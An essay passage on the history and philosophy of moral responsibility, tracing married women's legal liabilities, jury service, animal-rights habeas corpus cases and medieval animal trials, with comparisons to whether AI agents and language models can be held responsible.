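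Tom has the best chance of full compensation in 1900, when two people are liable for his injury. In 1940 Daniel is no longer liable, and £40 of Tom's compensation depends on what Ruth later earns or inherits. The 1882 Act helped victims by making married women liable, whereas the 1935 Act ended the liability of husbands, who could often pay. The history site Women's Legal Landmarks (2024), in its entry on the 1935 Act, suggests that this change might be seen as a victory for men as much as for women. It adds that men's actions drove the change to a considerable extent.

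### Crimes with and without a husband

Coverture prevented a wife from suing without her husband, but it was never a general defence to crime. Blackstone wrote in the fourth volume of the *Commentaries* that a wife who offended alone was responsible for her offence "as much as any feme-sole". An American edition of 1803 adds a story that a member of Parliament was said to have told the House of Commons in 1777. In the story, a press gang had seized a London workman for the navy, and his creditors had taken the furniture. His wife, who had just given birth in a garret, tried to steal a small piece of linen from a shop to clothe the baby. A court sentenced her to death, and she was hanged at Tyburn.

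The law was harsher on wives for one crime, killing a spouse. Until 1828, a woman who killed her husband was guilty of petty treason, a kind of betrayal of a superior, while a man who killed his wife was guilty only of murder. Until 1790, the penalty for a woman convicted of petty treason was burning.

The main exception in a wife's favour was the presumption of marital coercion. If she committed theft or burglary in her husband's company, courts presumed that he had forced her and acquitted her. The presumption did not cover murder, treason or keeping a brothel. Blackstone's reason for the last exclusion was that wives played the main part in running a household and that women's "intrigues" usually lay behind the offence.

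The presumption was closer to an excuse than to an exemption. Blackstone discussed it under compulsion, next to threats of death, and separately from infancy and madness. The wife understood what she was doing, but the law attributed the will behind it to her husband. Unusually for an excuse, she didn't have to show that he had put any pressure on her. Sons and servants who obeyed a father or master had no such defence. The exceptions also depended on ideas about authority. Blackstone reasoned that no one is subject to anyone else in a state of nature, so a wife's subjection could not excuse a crime against natural law, such as murder. And a husband who rebelled against the state had lost his own claim to obedience.

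People without rights could also be held responsible. The law treated enslaved people as property, but the 1803 edition records that in 1786 a Virginia county court convicted an enslaved man of murder for hanging someone on his master's orders, with his master present. The court recommended mercy because of the coercion, and he received a pardon.

In 1922, an upper-class woman charged alongside her husband over a betting fraud successfully relied on the presumption of marital coercion, and there was a public outcry. Women's organisations, most of them middle-class, were among those who wanted the presumption abolished, because it implied that a wife was her husband's property. Parliament abolished it in the *Criminal Justice Act 1925* but kept a narrower defence. A wife could still escape conviction for any crime except murder and treason if she proved that she had acted in her husband's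 presence and under his coercion.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended abolishing this defence in 1977 and again in 1993, arguing that a rule only for married women did not suit modern conditions. Parliament abolished it in the *Anti-Social Behaviour, Crime and Policing Act 2014*. According to *Marital coercion* (2014), the defence had last made headlines when Vicky Pryce used it unsuccessfully at her trial for perverting the course of justice. She had accepted penalty points for her husband's speeding.

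Not everyone thought equality required abolishing the defence. Susan Edwards, a law professor, argued in Family Law in 2013 that it was increasingly relevant to many wives who lived under a husband's power. Parliament could also have treated the sexes equally by extending the defence to husbands and unmarried partners. By abolishing it instead, Parliament made some women more answerable for what they did under pressure. A wife can still plead duress, as anyone can, but that generally requires a threat of death or serious injury.

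The legal historian Nicola Lacey gives another reason not to see the history as steady progress. In *Women, Crime, and Character* (2008), she compares the heroine of Daniel Defoe's *Moll Flanders* (1722), a thief and bigamist who manages her own career and ends up rich, with the heroine of Thomas Hardy's *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* (1891), who suffers one misfortune after another and hangs for murder. Lacey argues that readers found an enterprising female criminal much harder to imagine by the time of *Tess*, as ideas about femininity changed and courts slowly moved from judging defendants' character towards examining their state of mind. Women's share of defendants at London's main criminal court also fell sharply between the early eighteenth century and the end of the nineteenth.

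Two heroines are not much evidence about a whole society, and some of the fall in female defendants may be due to changes in which courts heard minor thefts. But if Lacey is even partly right, people came to see women as less capable of wrongdoing while women were gaining property rights.

### Juries and the vote

A responsibility practice needs people to judge as well as people to be judged. English courts had tried women for centuries before women could sit on an ordinary trial jury. The *Sex Disqualification (Removal) Act 1919* opened public offices and the professions to women, and the same sentence made jury service a duty for them by ending their exemption from "the liability to serve as a juror".

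The change was slower in practice. Judges could still order an all-male jury, and a woman could ask to be excused because of the nature of the evidence. According to First 100 Years' *The sacred year of 1919*, judges kept their power to exclude women until 1972, and some opponents objected that courts had too few lavatories for women. *Restricting the Juror Franchise in 1920s England and Wales* (2019) argues that, soon after the 1919 Act, reforms that the government presented as merely technical tightened the rules on who could serve.

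An all-male jury in Florida convicted Gwendolyn Hoyt of murder for killing her husband in 1957. Women in Florida could serve on juries only if they volunteered. In Hoyt's county, about 220 of some 46,000 registered women voters had volunteered, and only ten women were on a jury list of 10,000 names. Hoyt argued that this amounted to excluding women. The US Supreme Court disagreed in *Hoyt v. Florida* (1961). It held that Florida could give women the privilege of serving without the duty, because woman was "still regarded as the center of home and family life". At the time, three states barred women from juries entirely.

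The judges in *Hoyt* relied on a belief about where women were needed, and did not suggest that women were too irrational to weigh evidence. This made the exclusion look like a favour, so it was hard to challenge as an injury. But someone who is always excused from judging has no say in how the community holds people responsible, including people like herself.

The Court changed course in *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975). A Louisiana court had sentenced Billy Taylor to death for kidnapping. Women were 53% of those eligible for jury service in the area, but because Louisiana had a similar volunteer rule, there were no women among the 175 people from whom the court chose his jury. The US Supreme Court ruled that the Sixth Amendment entitles a defendant to a jury drawn from a fair cross-section of the community, and that a system that left out nearly all women did not provide one. The Court wrote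 that if women had ever been unqualified, or all so situated that none should have to serve, "that time has long since passed".

The Court's "if" leaves open whether the old rule had been a mistake. The Court also said that what counts as a fair cross-section can differ between times and places. Women came to share the duty of jury service because the Court enforced the right of a man, Taylor, to a jury pool that included them.

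Women gained the vote on a different timetable. In Britain, women over thirty who met a property test could vote from 1918, and women could vote on the same terms as men from 1928. American women had the vote nationally from 1920, but Florida reserved its juries for men until 1949. Utah, by contrast, had admitted women to juries in 1898. Jury duty therefore did not come automatically with the vote. Women had also been held responsible under the criminal law and had owed taxes for centuries before they could vote.

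### Wollstonecraft on duties

Mary Wollstonecraft based an argument on that order in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792). Men expected women to be faithful wives and careful mothers, and condemned them when they failed. Wollstonecraft replied that duties presuppose rights. If women lacked reason, they would have no claim to rights, but they would have no duties either, and men should judge their faults no more severely than the tricks of a horse (a comparison that Thomas Taylor's parody of the book soon exploited). If women do have duties, they must have the reason that entitles them to rights, so men could not consistently blame women for failing in their duties while denying them rights.

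Babies, who have rights but no duties, are not a counterexample to the argument, because it relies only on the claim that anyone with duties has rights. The Virginia case shows that people can punish someone while denying him nearly every right, though Wollstonecraft would say that doing so is unjust.

But Wollstonecraft's reasoning may not support the argument from history, which starts from rights that women gained and ends with machines being morally responsible. She started from responsibilities that women already had. Her reasoning could support giving rights to an artificial agent that people already rightly held to moral duties, but it does not support making a machine responsible because it has been given rights.

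### Mill on the evidence

Defenders of women's subordination often said that it suited women's nature. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill argued that no one could know this, because people had observed women only under the rule of men. He compared women to a tree grown with one half in a hothouse and the other in the snow. Some branches flourish and others are stunted, and the gardener supposes that the tree grows that way by itself. Husbands knew no better, since a husband usually knew only one woman well, and her dependence on him gave her reasons to hide what she thought. Mill added that there is no need to forbid women to do what they can't do, since competition will keep them out of occupations they are bad at.

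This supports the error-correction reading of the capacity-first view, but it also shows how a bad practice can hide the capacities on which responsibility depends. Mill proposed removing the restrictions and seeing what women did. But women's capacity for ordinary moral responsibility was already evident, because they had been keeping promises, running shops and standing trial for centuries, and their neighbours could see that they understood what they were doing.

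Mill's doubt about evidence also applies to language models, because developers train them to please their users. His solution, to stop interfering and see what natural abilities appear, works less well for models, since training produces all of their abilities.

### Women were already responsible

The capacity-first view, which treats past exclusion as a mistake about what women could do, is partly right. Arguments over education and the vote commonly included the false claim that women lacked judgment. But the legal rules often relied on marriage and domestic roles instead. Coverture forbade wives to do things that single women could do, the presumption of coercion depended on whether the husband was present, and the judges in *Hoyt* appealed to women's duties at home. Lawmakers often knew that women could understand and choose but subordinated them anyway, so their main error was about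 what women were owed.

This is consistent with the capacity-first view, whose defenders can point out that courts relied on women's capacities whenever they tried a woman for murder. But it makes the history less useful as a precedent for machines. People who hope that society will one day notice capacities it has overlooked in AI systems need a case in which that happened, and the history of women mostly doesn't provide one for responsibility.

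The practice-first view seems to fit the legal changes better. Chesterman calls personhood "a political achievement" and thinks that its expansion reflected changing moral feeling, not a discovery about what kinds of beings there are. Ruth's three sets of debts illustrate this, since her abilities stay the same while her liabilities change. But those are legal liabilities, which a legislature can change as it likes. The moral practice of blaming, thanking and forgiving included women throughout English history, unlike in Fischer and Ravizza's imaginary society, where nobody ever resents a woman. Husbands resented their wives' lies, and courts punished women's crimes.

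So on the practice-first view, too, women were responsible in 1800. Reform changed their position within the practice. They began to answer in their own names for things their husbands had answered for, and they gained a formal role in judging others. These large changes show that even a very old arrangement of rights and liabilities can be unjust and can end, but they are not an example of a responsibility practice expanding to include a kind of agent it had previously excluded.

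### What women asked for

Women did much of the work of changing the law. *Property of Married Women*, an 1858 article in the *English Woman's Journal*, describes petitions that a couple of women started in 1855 against the law on wives' property and earnings. One petition reached Parliament in March 1856 with 3,000 women's signatures, and others from around the country had more than 26,000 from women and men. In the *Hoyt* case, Dorothy Kenyon, a lawyer and longtime advocate of women's rights, argued in a brief that Florida's rule systematically kept women off juries. Kenyon lost, but the Court adopted much the same view of such rules fourteen years later.

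They also needed the support of men, who held every seat in the parliaments of 1870 and 1882. As a member of Parliament, Mill co-sponsored a bill on married women's property and was the first member to demand votes for women.

The campaigns are evidence under both views. A woman who petitioned Parliament was giving reasons and judging a law unjust, which requires the capacities that a capacity-first philosopher looks for. She was also demanding better treatment from other people and expecting an answer, which is how Strawson describes a participant in the practice.

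Some campaigners asked for legal responsibilities as well as rights. Some women's organisations wanted to end the presumption of coercion, which could keep a guilty wife out of prison. Others objected to the income tax law, which treated a wife's income as her husband's and made him responsible for the tax on it. Elizabeth Wilks, a London doctor and suffragist, refused to pay, and in 1912 the authorities sent her husband Mark, a schoolteacher, to Brixton prison for a debt that she insisted was hers.

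## Animals and the link between rights and responsibility

Some of the women who campaigned against coverture asked for duties as well as rights. Animals have asked for neither, but people who think moral progress will continue usually name them as the next group to receive rights. To defend this view, they have had to argue that a being can have rights without responsibilities.

### A parody and a reply

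The philosopher Thomas Taylor published *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes* anonymously in 1792, the same year as Wollstonecraft's book. It parodies her and Thomas Paine's *Rights of Man*. Taylor mockingly congratulates Paine on convincing thousands that men are equal, and Wollstonecraft on proving that women equal men even in bodily strength, though she had conceded that men are stronger. He then argues that animals are equal to humans because other abilities make up for their lesser reason, such as a lion's strength, a hare's speed and a spider's spinning. He also pretends to hope that abler writers will soon defend the rights of vegetables and minerals.

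The joke is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which attacks an argument by drawing an absurd conclusion from it. If Wollstonecraft's reasoning shows that women have rights, it also shows that horses do. Horses obviously have no rights, so the reasoning must be bad. One can answer that her reasoning doesn't apply to horses, or that rights for horses aren't absurd.

The first answer is easy to defend. Wollstonecraft inferred women's reason and rights from their duties, and hardly anyone thinks that a horse has duties. Taylor may have seen the difficulty, because he spends his second chapter arguing that animals do reason. He takes the chapter's material from the ancient philosopher Porphyry, who argued in earnest that animals plan ahead, teach one another and talk in ways that people can't follow. A century later, in *Animals' Rights*, the reformer Henry Salt cited Taylor's book as an example of how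 what one generation mocks can become reality in the next.

Singer (1986), in *All Animals Are Equal*, gives the second answer. He agrees that dogs can't have a right to vote, because they can't understand what voting is. But he argues that equality requires equal *consideration*, not identical rights. Many feminists claim a right to abortion, and it doesn't follow that men must have it too. Equal consideration means giving the same weight to similar interests, whoever has them. If Ruth's cat and her nephew have equally painful abscesses, the cat's pain counts for as much as the boy's. The boy should still go to school when the cat need not, because he has an interest in learning to read that the cat lacks.

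Singer treats equality as a rule about how to treat others. He doesn't base it on equal abilities, because people differ in intelligence, in kindness and even in how much they can suffer. Following Jeremy Bentham, he applies the rule to every being that can suffer or enjoy life. A mouse has an interest in not being kicked along the road, while a stone has no interests at all. Singer uses the term "speciesism" for giving the mouse's interest less weight because it is a mouse, and he compares this to racism and sexism.

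This is a good reply to Taylor, but it concerns only who can be wronged. Animals can enter what Singer elsewhere calls the expanding circle of moral concern without being able to answer for what they do. So if animals do come after women in a series, it is a series of moral patients, or beings that can be wronged.

### Infants, disabled people and the limits of comparison

Newborn babies can't reason or bear duties, and some people with severe brain damage never will, but nearly everyone thinks that these human beings have rights. So an animal's inability to do these things can't be enough to rule out its having rights, and anyone who wants to exclude animals has to find some other difference. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases, a name that many people find insulting.

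Singer gives the example of a scientist who would run a harmful experiment on an adult ape but not on an orphaned human infant. The ape is more aware of what is happening to it and, as far as anyone can tell, at least as sensitive to pain. One defense of this choice is that the infant will grow up. Singer replies that this reasoning would cast doubt even on contraception, since an egg and a sperm together have the same potential, and that it doesn't apply to a human being with permanent brain damage. Another defense is that all human beings have an intrinsic dignity, but Singer thinks this only restates the claim that needs defending.

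The argument requires consistency, which one could achieve by protecting some human beings less instead of protecting animals more, so disabled people have reason to be wary of it. The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, has objected that comparing people like her daughter to animals misdescribes them and ignores their relationships. Singer adds to the concern when he asks why every human being should have a dignity that no pig can have, because his list of examples puts people with intellectual disabilities next to psychopaths, Hitler and Stalin.

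The objection is stronger against some uses of the argument than others. Citing babies as a counterexample, because they have rights without duties, doesn't imply that they are otherwise like chimpanzees. But when Singer discusses experiments, he ranks human beings and animals on a single scale of awareness, which is much harder to separate from the insult.

Women and enslaved people have a further reason to object to the comparison with animals. The people who excluded them often spoke of them as if they could not answer for themselves, while relying every day on their ability to do so. Describing animals as simply the next group to gain rights can make it sound as though women, too, had been waiting for someone else to speak for them.

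### Tommy the chimpanzee

New York courts have had to decide whether a being must have duties to have rights. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, brought the cases by asking for *habeas corpus*, a procedure in which a judge makes a captor justify holding someone. One case concerned Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owners kept him on their property in Gloversville. The group's experts testified that chimpanzees are self-aware and direct their own behaviour. The group did not accuse the owners of breaking any law on keeping animals.

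Peters (2014), in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, wrote for a unanimous appeal court that Tommy, a chimpanzee, was not a legal person. Her main reason came from social contract theory, which says that society grants rights in exchange for a stated or implied agreement to accept responsibilities. On this view, companies qualify as legal persons because they too have duties. A chimpanzee can't bear legal duties or be held legally accountable for its actions, so Peters thought it inappropriate to give one a right to liberty.

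Babies are the obvious difficulty for linking rights to duties, and Peters addressed them in a footnote. She wrote that some human beings are less able to bear duties than others, but that human beings *collectively* have this ability and no other species does.

Steven Wise, who represented Tommy's side, complained in *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood* that it was unprecedented to make the capacity for any legal right depend on an ability to bear duties. The most influential criticism came from a judge on New York's highest court, which in 2018 declined to hear a later appeal on behalf of Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, Fahey (2018) agreed with that result but not with the lower courts' reasoning. He argued that no one thinks it improper to seek habeas corpus for a baby or a parent with dementia,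 so a being need not be a moral agent to be a moral patient with a right to redress. If the courts reply that babies are at least human, they are basing the right on species membership rather than on the ability to bear duties. Fahey still wondered whether the court should have heard Tommy's case in 2015, when it first had the chance.

I̶t is hard to see how the footnote survives this.

A defender of the link between rights and responsibility could make a stronger case by changing the contract. People who agree on rules for living together know that they were once babies, that they may have children, and that they may lose their minds in old age. They would want the rules to protect human beings in all these conditions, which explains why babies have rights without duties. But the same people may also care about animals, as New York's laws against torturing and abandoning them suggest. On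 this version, an animal's rights depend on what the people who bear duties are willing to accept, not on whether the animal can bear duties itself.

### Happy the elephant

Happy, an Asian elephant, had lived at the Bronx Zoo for about 45 years when her case reached the same court in 2022. Two of her companions had died, and the zoo kept her apart from its one other elephant because they did not get along. The Nonhuman Rights Project wanted a court to move her to a sanctuary. According to the University of Cincinnati Law Review's *The Sad Case of Happy the Elephant* (2022), the judges rejected the claim five to two.

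Writing for the majority in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*, DiFiore repeated the point about duties more cautiously, saying that legal personhood is "often connected" with the capacity to bear them. She relied more on three other reasons. She argued that habeas corpus protects human beings because they are human, however intelligent an elephant may be. She added that in New York it normally leads to release, whereas Happy would only have moved from one enclosure to another. She also argued that a ruling for Happy would threaten farming, medical research and pet ownership. The choice view recommends reasons of this last kind, because they concern the effects of moving the boundary.

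Judge Rowan Wilson dissented and attacked the link between rights and duties directly, using an analysis that the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld published in 1913. If one person has a right that another stay off her land, the other person has a duty to stay off it. A right of this kind always comes with a duty, but the duty belongs to someone else. So "no rights without duties" is true if it means that Ruth's cat can have a right to its dinner only if somebody, such as Tom, has a duty to feed it. The slogan excludes animals only if it means that the cat must have duties too, and Hohfeld's analysis does not support that reading.

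Wilson also argued that animals already have many legal rights. For example, he concluded that bald eagles have a right not to be captured because federal law punishes people who capture or kill them. This doesn't follow, because a law can protect something without giving it rights, as a law against damaging Stonehenge gives none to the stones. On one of the two main theories of rights, the duty must exist at least partly for the right holder's sake. A law against torturing dogs more plausibly meets this condition than one that protects eagles as a national emblem. On the other theory, the holder must have some control over the duty, though a representative can exercise it, as a guardian does for a child. Wilson cited a group of British legal academics who argued that Happy could meet either condition.

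In a footnote, he went further and questioned whether animals lack responsibilities. He argued that dogs guard livestock, the US Navy has trained dolphins to protect sailors, and Happy could trample her keepers but knows not to, while an estimated 70% of Americans have committed an offence that could have put them in jail. This argument is the weakest part of the dissent. People can break the law only because they have a duty to obey it. Happy's gentleness might come from affection, habit or training, so it isn't evidence that she recognises an obligation.

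### A wife, a child and an elephant

Wilson compared Happy's case with earlier ones in which judges had used habeas corpus to help enslaved people, wives and children. The majority called this an "odious comparison", and Wilson knew it was delicate. He opens his dissent with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from the Congo whom the same zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906, and immediately states that Benga was a human being and Happy is not. He made the comparison to show what courts can do. They had sometimes freed people whom the ordinary law left in someone else's power, so he did not think the lack of a precedent for freeing an elephant was an objection.

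Some of his examples come from the law of coverture. Catherine Marsden's husband locked her in a hayloft after she began proceedings to make him support her, and a court ordered her release. Michael Lister kidnapped his wife, Lady Rawlinson, as she left church, because she would not give him more money. The judges accepted that a husband had power over his wife, but held that Lister had given up some of it by signing a separation agreement with her.

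These cases show that the procedure was flexible, but wives are a poor precedent for Happy. Lady Rawlinson could manage her own estate, and make and keep an agreement, while her husband was still claiming the right to confine her. A better precedent is Anne Bissell, who was six when her parents fought over her in 1774. The common law favoured her father, but Lord Mansfield did what seemed best for Anne and sent her to a school where both parents could visit. English law set the minimum age for guilt of any crime at seven, so her case does not show that six-year-olds are responsible for what they do. Like Happy, she needed someone to bring the case for her and could only move from one kind of custody to another.

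Courts still disagree about whether habeas corpus can apply to animals. In 2016 a court in Mendoza, Argentina, granted it to a chimpanzee named Cecilia and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court denied it to five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs, holding that the state's habeas corpus law covers only persons and that no nonhuman animal is a person, however sophisticated its mind.

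Whichever side is right, these cases give little support to the argument from history. If Fahey and Wilson are right, animals can gain rights without becoming responsible, so their gaining rights would not show that responsibility was spreading too. If Peters is right, animals must be able to bear responsibilities before they can have the rights, and someone would first have to show that they have this ability.

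### Dogs at play

In *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency*, Behdadi argues that dogs, wolves and coyotes are moral agents because they take part in responsibility practices. The argument relies on the practice-first view, which holds that anything that takes part in such a practice is a moral agent. The evidence that these animals do so comes mostly from play.

A dog invites another to play with a play bow, crouching on its front legs with its rear in the air. If the other dog is looking away, the first dog barks or paws at it before bowing. As they bite, growl and chase, they bow more often when the play gets rough and could be mistaken for a fight. Stronger dogs hold back, and sometimes roll over as if they were losing. Behdadi finds close parallels to human blame and apology in how dogs behave when play goes wrong, although most of the behaviour also has a simpler explanation.

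| What happens | Behdadi's reading | A simpler reading |
|---|---|---|
| A dog that gets a hard bite stops, squints and cocks its head. | It asks for an explanation. | It is startled and waits to see what comes next. |
| The dog that bit it bows. | It apologises, or explains that it was only playing. | It wants the game to go on. |
| Other dogs avoid one that invites play and then attacks. | They blame it. | They have learned that it hurts them. |
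| Adults are mild with young dogs that break the rules. | They exempt them, as people exempt children. | Young dogs are less of a threat. |

Behdadi's main reply to the simpler readings is her Function Argument. Wolves and humans both live in groups, cooperate and share food, and both have to control the conflicts that group life causes. Their practices have the same purpose, keeping the peace, and Behdadi argues that they also work in the same way. Members recognise norms, come to care about following them, and react when others don't. Play seldom turns into a fight, even between dogs of very different sizes, and fear of punishment would not explain why a big dog is gentle with a small one that can't hurt it. Behdadi concludes that dogs have internalised the rules.

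A big dog may be gentle simply because it wants to go on playing, though, since rough dogs lose their playmates. The rules of play might also be no more moral than the rules of football. A footballer who handles the ball is penalised, but he has not usually done anything morally wrong. The best candidate for a moral rule among dogs is the one against hurting a playmate, because it at least concerns another animal's pain.

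In reply to the objection that dogs can't ask for or give reasons, Behdadi says that people often do both without words. If a stranger shoves her in a cafeteria queue, she may say "ouch" and glare at him, and he may look surprised and raise his open hands. It is fair to say that she has asked him for an explanation and he has given one. But if she weren't satisfied, she could ask why he hadn't looked where he was going, and he could tell her. The two dogs whose play Behdadi describes, Jethro and Zeke, can't ask for or give a further explanation. When Jethro bites too hard, he bows, and Zeke either keeps playing or stops.

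The more basic, capacity-first objection is that behaving as a norm requires is not enough for praise or blame, because the behaviour has to come from the right kind of process. Many philosophers think this process includes conscious moral judgment, which gives an agent knowledge and control of what it is doing. Behdadi replies that people make many of their own moral judgments automatically, and that the reasons they give afterwards are often not the real ones. That is a good reason not to set the standard too high, but it doesn't remove the difference between people and dogs. No dog is known to have objected to the rules of play, while a person who usually acts on habit can still stop and ask whether the habit is right, as Elizabeth Wilks did when she refused to let her husband answer for her taxes.

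If Behdadi is right, Jethro is responsible *to Zeke*, but he may not be responsible to Ruth for chewing her shoes. Behdadi leaves open how far dogs can take part in our practices and we in theirs. Dogs also played like this long before philosophers noticed. If their play makes them moral agents, people who come to see them that way have learned something about dogs rather than made them responsible by changing a human practice.

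### Monkeys that went hungry

In 1964, researchers in Chicago gave rhesus monkeys a device that delivered food but also gave another monkey a painful electric shock. Most of the monkeys avoided getting food this way. One went without for five days and another for twelve. *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* (Simoneau-Gilbert, 2025) begins with this experiment and argues that some animals have a degree of moral agency.

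In emotional contagion, the simplest form of empathy, one animal catches another's feeling. Simoneau-Gilbert argues that an animal that suffers along with another has access to the fact that suffering is bad, even if it has no concept of badness. If it can also tell when someone inflicts suffering on purpose, she argues, it has access to what makes this wrong. Drawing on Strawson, she adds that animals that form relationships come to expect that others will not hurt them deliberately, and that their anger expresses this expectation.

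However, a monkey may leave the device alone because it hates the noise, much as someone closes a window on a crying baby next door. Simoneau-Gilbert considers the objection that animals have only this sort of aversion. Her example of rats is more persuasive than the one about monkeys. In one study, rats helped another rat in need before they ate some chocolate chips, although helping took more effort than ignoring it.

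She thinks that moral agency comes in degrees and can be separated from moral responsibility, so an animal might act well or badly without being answerable for it. She also concludes that people may be justified in holding some domesticated animals responsible. But when parents treat a child as responsible a little early, as Strawson described, they can count on the child growing up. Training improves a puppy's behaviour, but the adult dog still can't discuss whether the training was fair.

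### Complaining without being to blame

In *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*, Behdadi also proposes a more direct link between being a moral patient and being a moral agent. Behdadi distinguishes two roles in a responsibility practice. An *addressee* is someone others can blame or praise, and an *addressor* is someone who can make moral claims on others. Philosophers who exempt animals from responsibility usually mean that animals are not addressees, but they tend to stop treating them as addressors as well. Behdadi argues that people have a pro tanto reason to treat every moral patient as an addressor, because those who see an animal only as an object of care are likely to miss things that matter.

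Suppose Tom does feed Ruth's cat. He fills the bowl twice a day and thinks no more about it. If he saw the cat as able to complain, he might notice that it cries at a closed door, and wonder whether he owes it more than food. Tom would do well to see the cat this way, but that doesn't show that the cat is making a claim.

The cat's position would be almost the reverse of women's position in court before they could sit on juries, because the cat could complain of others without being subject to complaint itself. Behdadi says explicitly that her argument does not make every moral patient an addressee. It therefore gives animals a place in the practice without making them responsible for anything. People who want to blame machines need machines to be addressees, a role the argument does not provide.

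### Dogs as a model for machines

Floridi and Sanders compared artificial agents with dogs, such as a dog that finds missing people. It saves lives, and the people it finds may be very grateful, but for the dog the search is a game. So they count it as a moral agent but not as responsible. When a program is "accountable" in their sense, people can monitor it, modify it, disconnect it from the network or delete it without supposing that it deserves such treatment. Medieval courts, by contrast, apparently thought that the pigs they put on trial deserved punishment.

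This is a useful way to ask which system caused a harm and what to do about it. But it counts machines as moral agents only by requiring much less of a moral agent. Critics who say that no program is a moral agent usually mean that no program can be blameworthy, and Floridi and Sanders agree that no existing program is. If Behdadi is right, their example also underestimates the dog's moral capacities.

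A more recent proposal is to "domesticate" AI agents. People live and work safely with animals that can't reason about morality by breeding and training them and making owners responsible for them. On this proposal, people should aim for AI agents with the competence of a guide dog, which acts as the rules require without understanding why, and it is a mistake to try to build a machine with a human conscience. Humans would still make the rules and would answer for it when an AI agent broke them. The rules would vary with the agent and its relationship to the people around it, so a robot that looks after someone with dementia would need stricter limits than one in a factory. Some agents, like some animals, might be too dangerous to keep.

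Much of this is sensible, but AI agents differ from dogs in ways that weaken the comparison. It took thousands of years to turn wolves into dogs, and a bad-tempered dog can bite only the people near it. A company can train a new model in months and run it in many places at once, and the model's users may have had no part in forming its habits. The proposal also assumes that AI agents have no interests and that people may therefore take all the benefits of working with them, which would be unacceptable if a system could suffer.

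The proposal also assumes that AI agents, like animals, can't step back and question the rules. Language models can now write detailed criticisms of the rules people give them. Perhaps this only imitates reflection, but dogs don't do anything that even looks like it, so comparing the models with dogs won't help settle whether they really reflect.

Hakli and Mäkelä had already argued that, for questions about responsibility, organised groups are a better comparison for robots than animals are. Animals resemble adult humans in being able to feel but differ from them in rationality, which people usually cite when they call adults moral agents. Comparing robots with animals therefore tends to lead to the question of whether robots can be wronged. Groups can reason and plan, they outperform individuals at some tasks, and people construct them for a purpose. The main difference is that a group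 can act only through its members, who stay in control of what they do, while a robot can act without anyone's continuous control.

Dogs and language models also raise opposite doubts. Dogs almost certainly have feelings, but it is much less clear that they can understand reasons. A language model can state the reasons against what it did and write a suitable apology, but it is unclear whether it feels or cares about anything. Evidence that dogs are responsible for how they treat each other would therefore do little to show that a language model could be responsible for what it does.

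## Whether the conditions for blame have changed

Medieval courts that hanged pigs seem to have held animals responsible for crimes, which no modern court does. If so, responsibility practices have changed in whom they include, though by becoming narrower. The law on accidents, insanity and childhood has changed too, and people in different societies still judge the same act differently. Some of these differences concern the conditions for blame, the way people respond to harm, or perhaps the concept of responsibility itself, rather than who can be responsible.

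### Pigs on the gallows

Courts in parts of France, Switzerland, Italy and Germany tried animals between the thirteenth and late nineteenth centuries. *Medieval Animal Trials* (2013) describes both criminal trials of individual animals that had hurt people and church trials of groups of animals that had damaged property.

Much of the writing on the animal trials relies on a 1906 book by Edward Payson Evans, which MacGregor (2019), in *Criminalising Animals in Medieval France*, considers dubious at times. MacGregor examined the receipts that officials filed for the cost of executions. In 1349 the prison at Pont-de-l'Arche in Normandy held a pig for 146 days for eating a child. Its keep cost two deniers a day, the same as for Michiel Lion, who spent 181 days there on suspicion of stealing cloth. In 1317 a horse killed a man at Bondy, near Paris, and its owner hid it. The judges made him pay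 a fine and the value of the horse, and officials dragged and hanged a figure of the horse instead.

In another case, from 1457, a sow killed a five-year-old boy in the Burgundian village of Savigny. Her six piglets were nearby, covered in blood, according to Popular Science's *In medieval France, murderous pigs faced trial and execution*. The court sentenced the sow to hang but did not condemn the piglets, because nobody could prove that they had joined in.

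Historians disagree about the purpose of animal trials, as did lawyers at the time. Evans attributed them to superstition. The thirteenth-century jurist Philippe de Beaumanoir thought it absurd to sentence a pig to death and concluded that lords did it for the money. But *Pigs Might Try* points out that a lord who hanged a pig could not keep it, and that the proceedings cost him money. In 1386 an executioner travelled nearly eighty kilometres to the town of Duesme to kill a single pig. *Animal Trials* (Dinzelbacher, 2002) takes such expenses as the best proof that the courts were serious. Another jurist, Pierre Ayrault, thought that the sight of a pig on a gibbet might persuade parents not to leave small children alone.

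It is hard to tell from this whether anyone *blamed* the pigs. Clerks usually wrote that the animal had "murdered" the child, and one French compilation of customs defined murder as deliberate or planned killing. MacGregor infers that courts took the animals to have killed with malice. But most legal writers of the period distinguished murder from other homicide by whether the killer acted in secret, and a pig can attack a child when nobody is looking without having planned it. MacGregor also notes that people who killed in sudden anger could ask for a pardon on that ground, while records seldom describe animals as killing in sudden anger. If excuses are part of holding someone responsible, as Strawson thought, courts punished the pigs without doing much else that holding someone responsible involves.

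The end of the animal trials changed how people respond to harm. It could count as a change in who can be responsible only if the courts believed that a pig could deserve to hang, and Beaumanoir, at least, did not believe this. If the courts did believe it, a conventionalist has to say that the pig at Pont-de-l'Arche really was to blame, because the practice of the time treated pigs as blameworthy, whereas most people would rather say that the courts were wrong about pigs.

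### Oxen, swords and the Crown

In English law, by contrast, an animal or object that caused someone's death became a *deodand*, from the Latin for "to be given to God", and the Crown could take it. Legal History Miscellany's *Carts, Ships, and Trains* (2020) traces the rule in medieval England, but it was still in force in 1845, when the lawyer and politician Lord Campbell explained it to the House of Lords. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said that the Crown could take an ox that gored a man, or a horse if somebody fell from it and died. He added that if a man borrowed his sword without asking and killed someone with it, Campbell would lose the sword.

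Campbell said this was not a punishment for the owner. The rule didn't apply if malice or culpable negligence made the death murder or manslaughter. It required only that the sword had caused a death, so nobody had to think the sword had done wrong.

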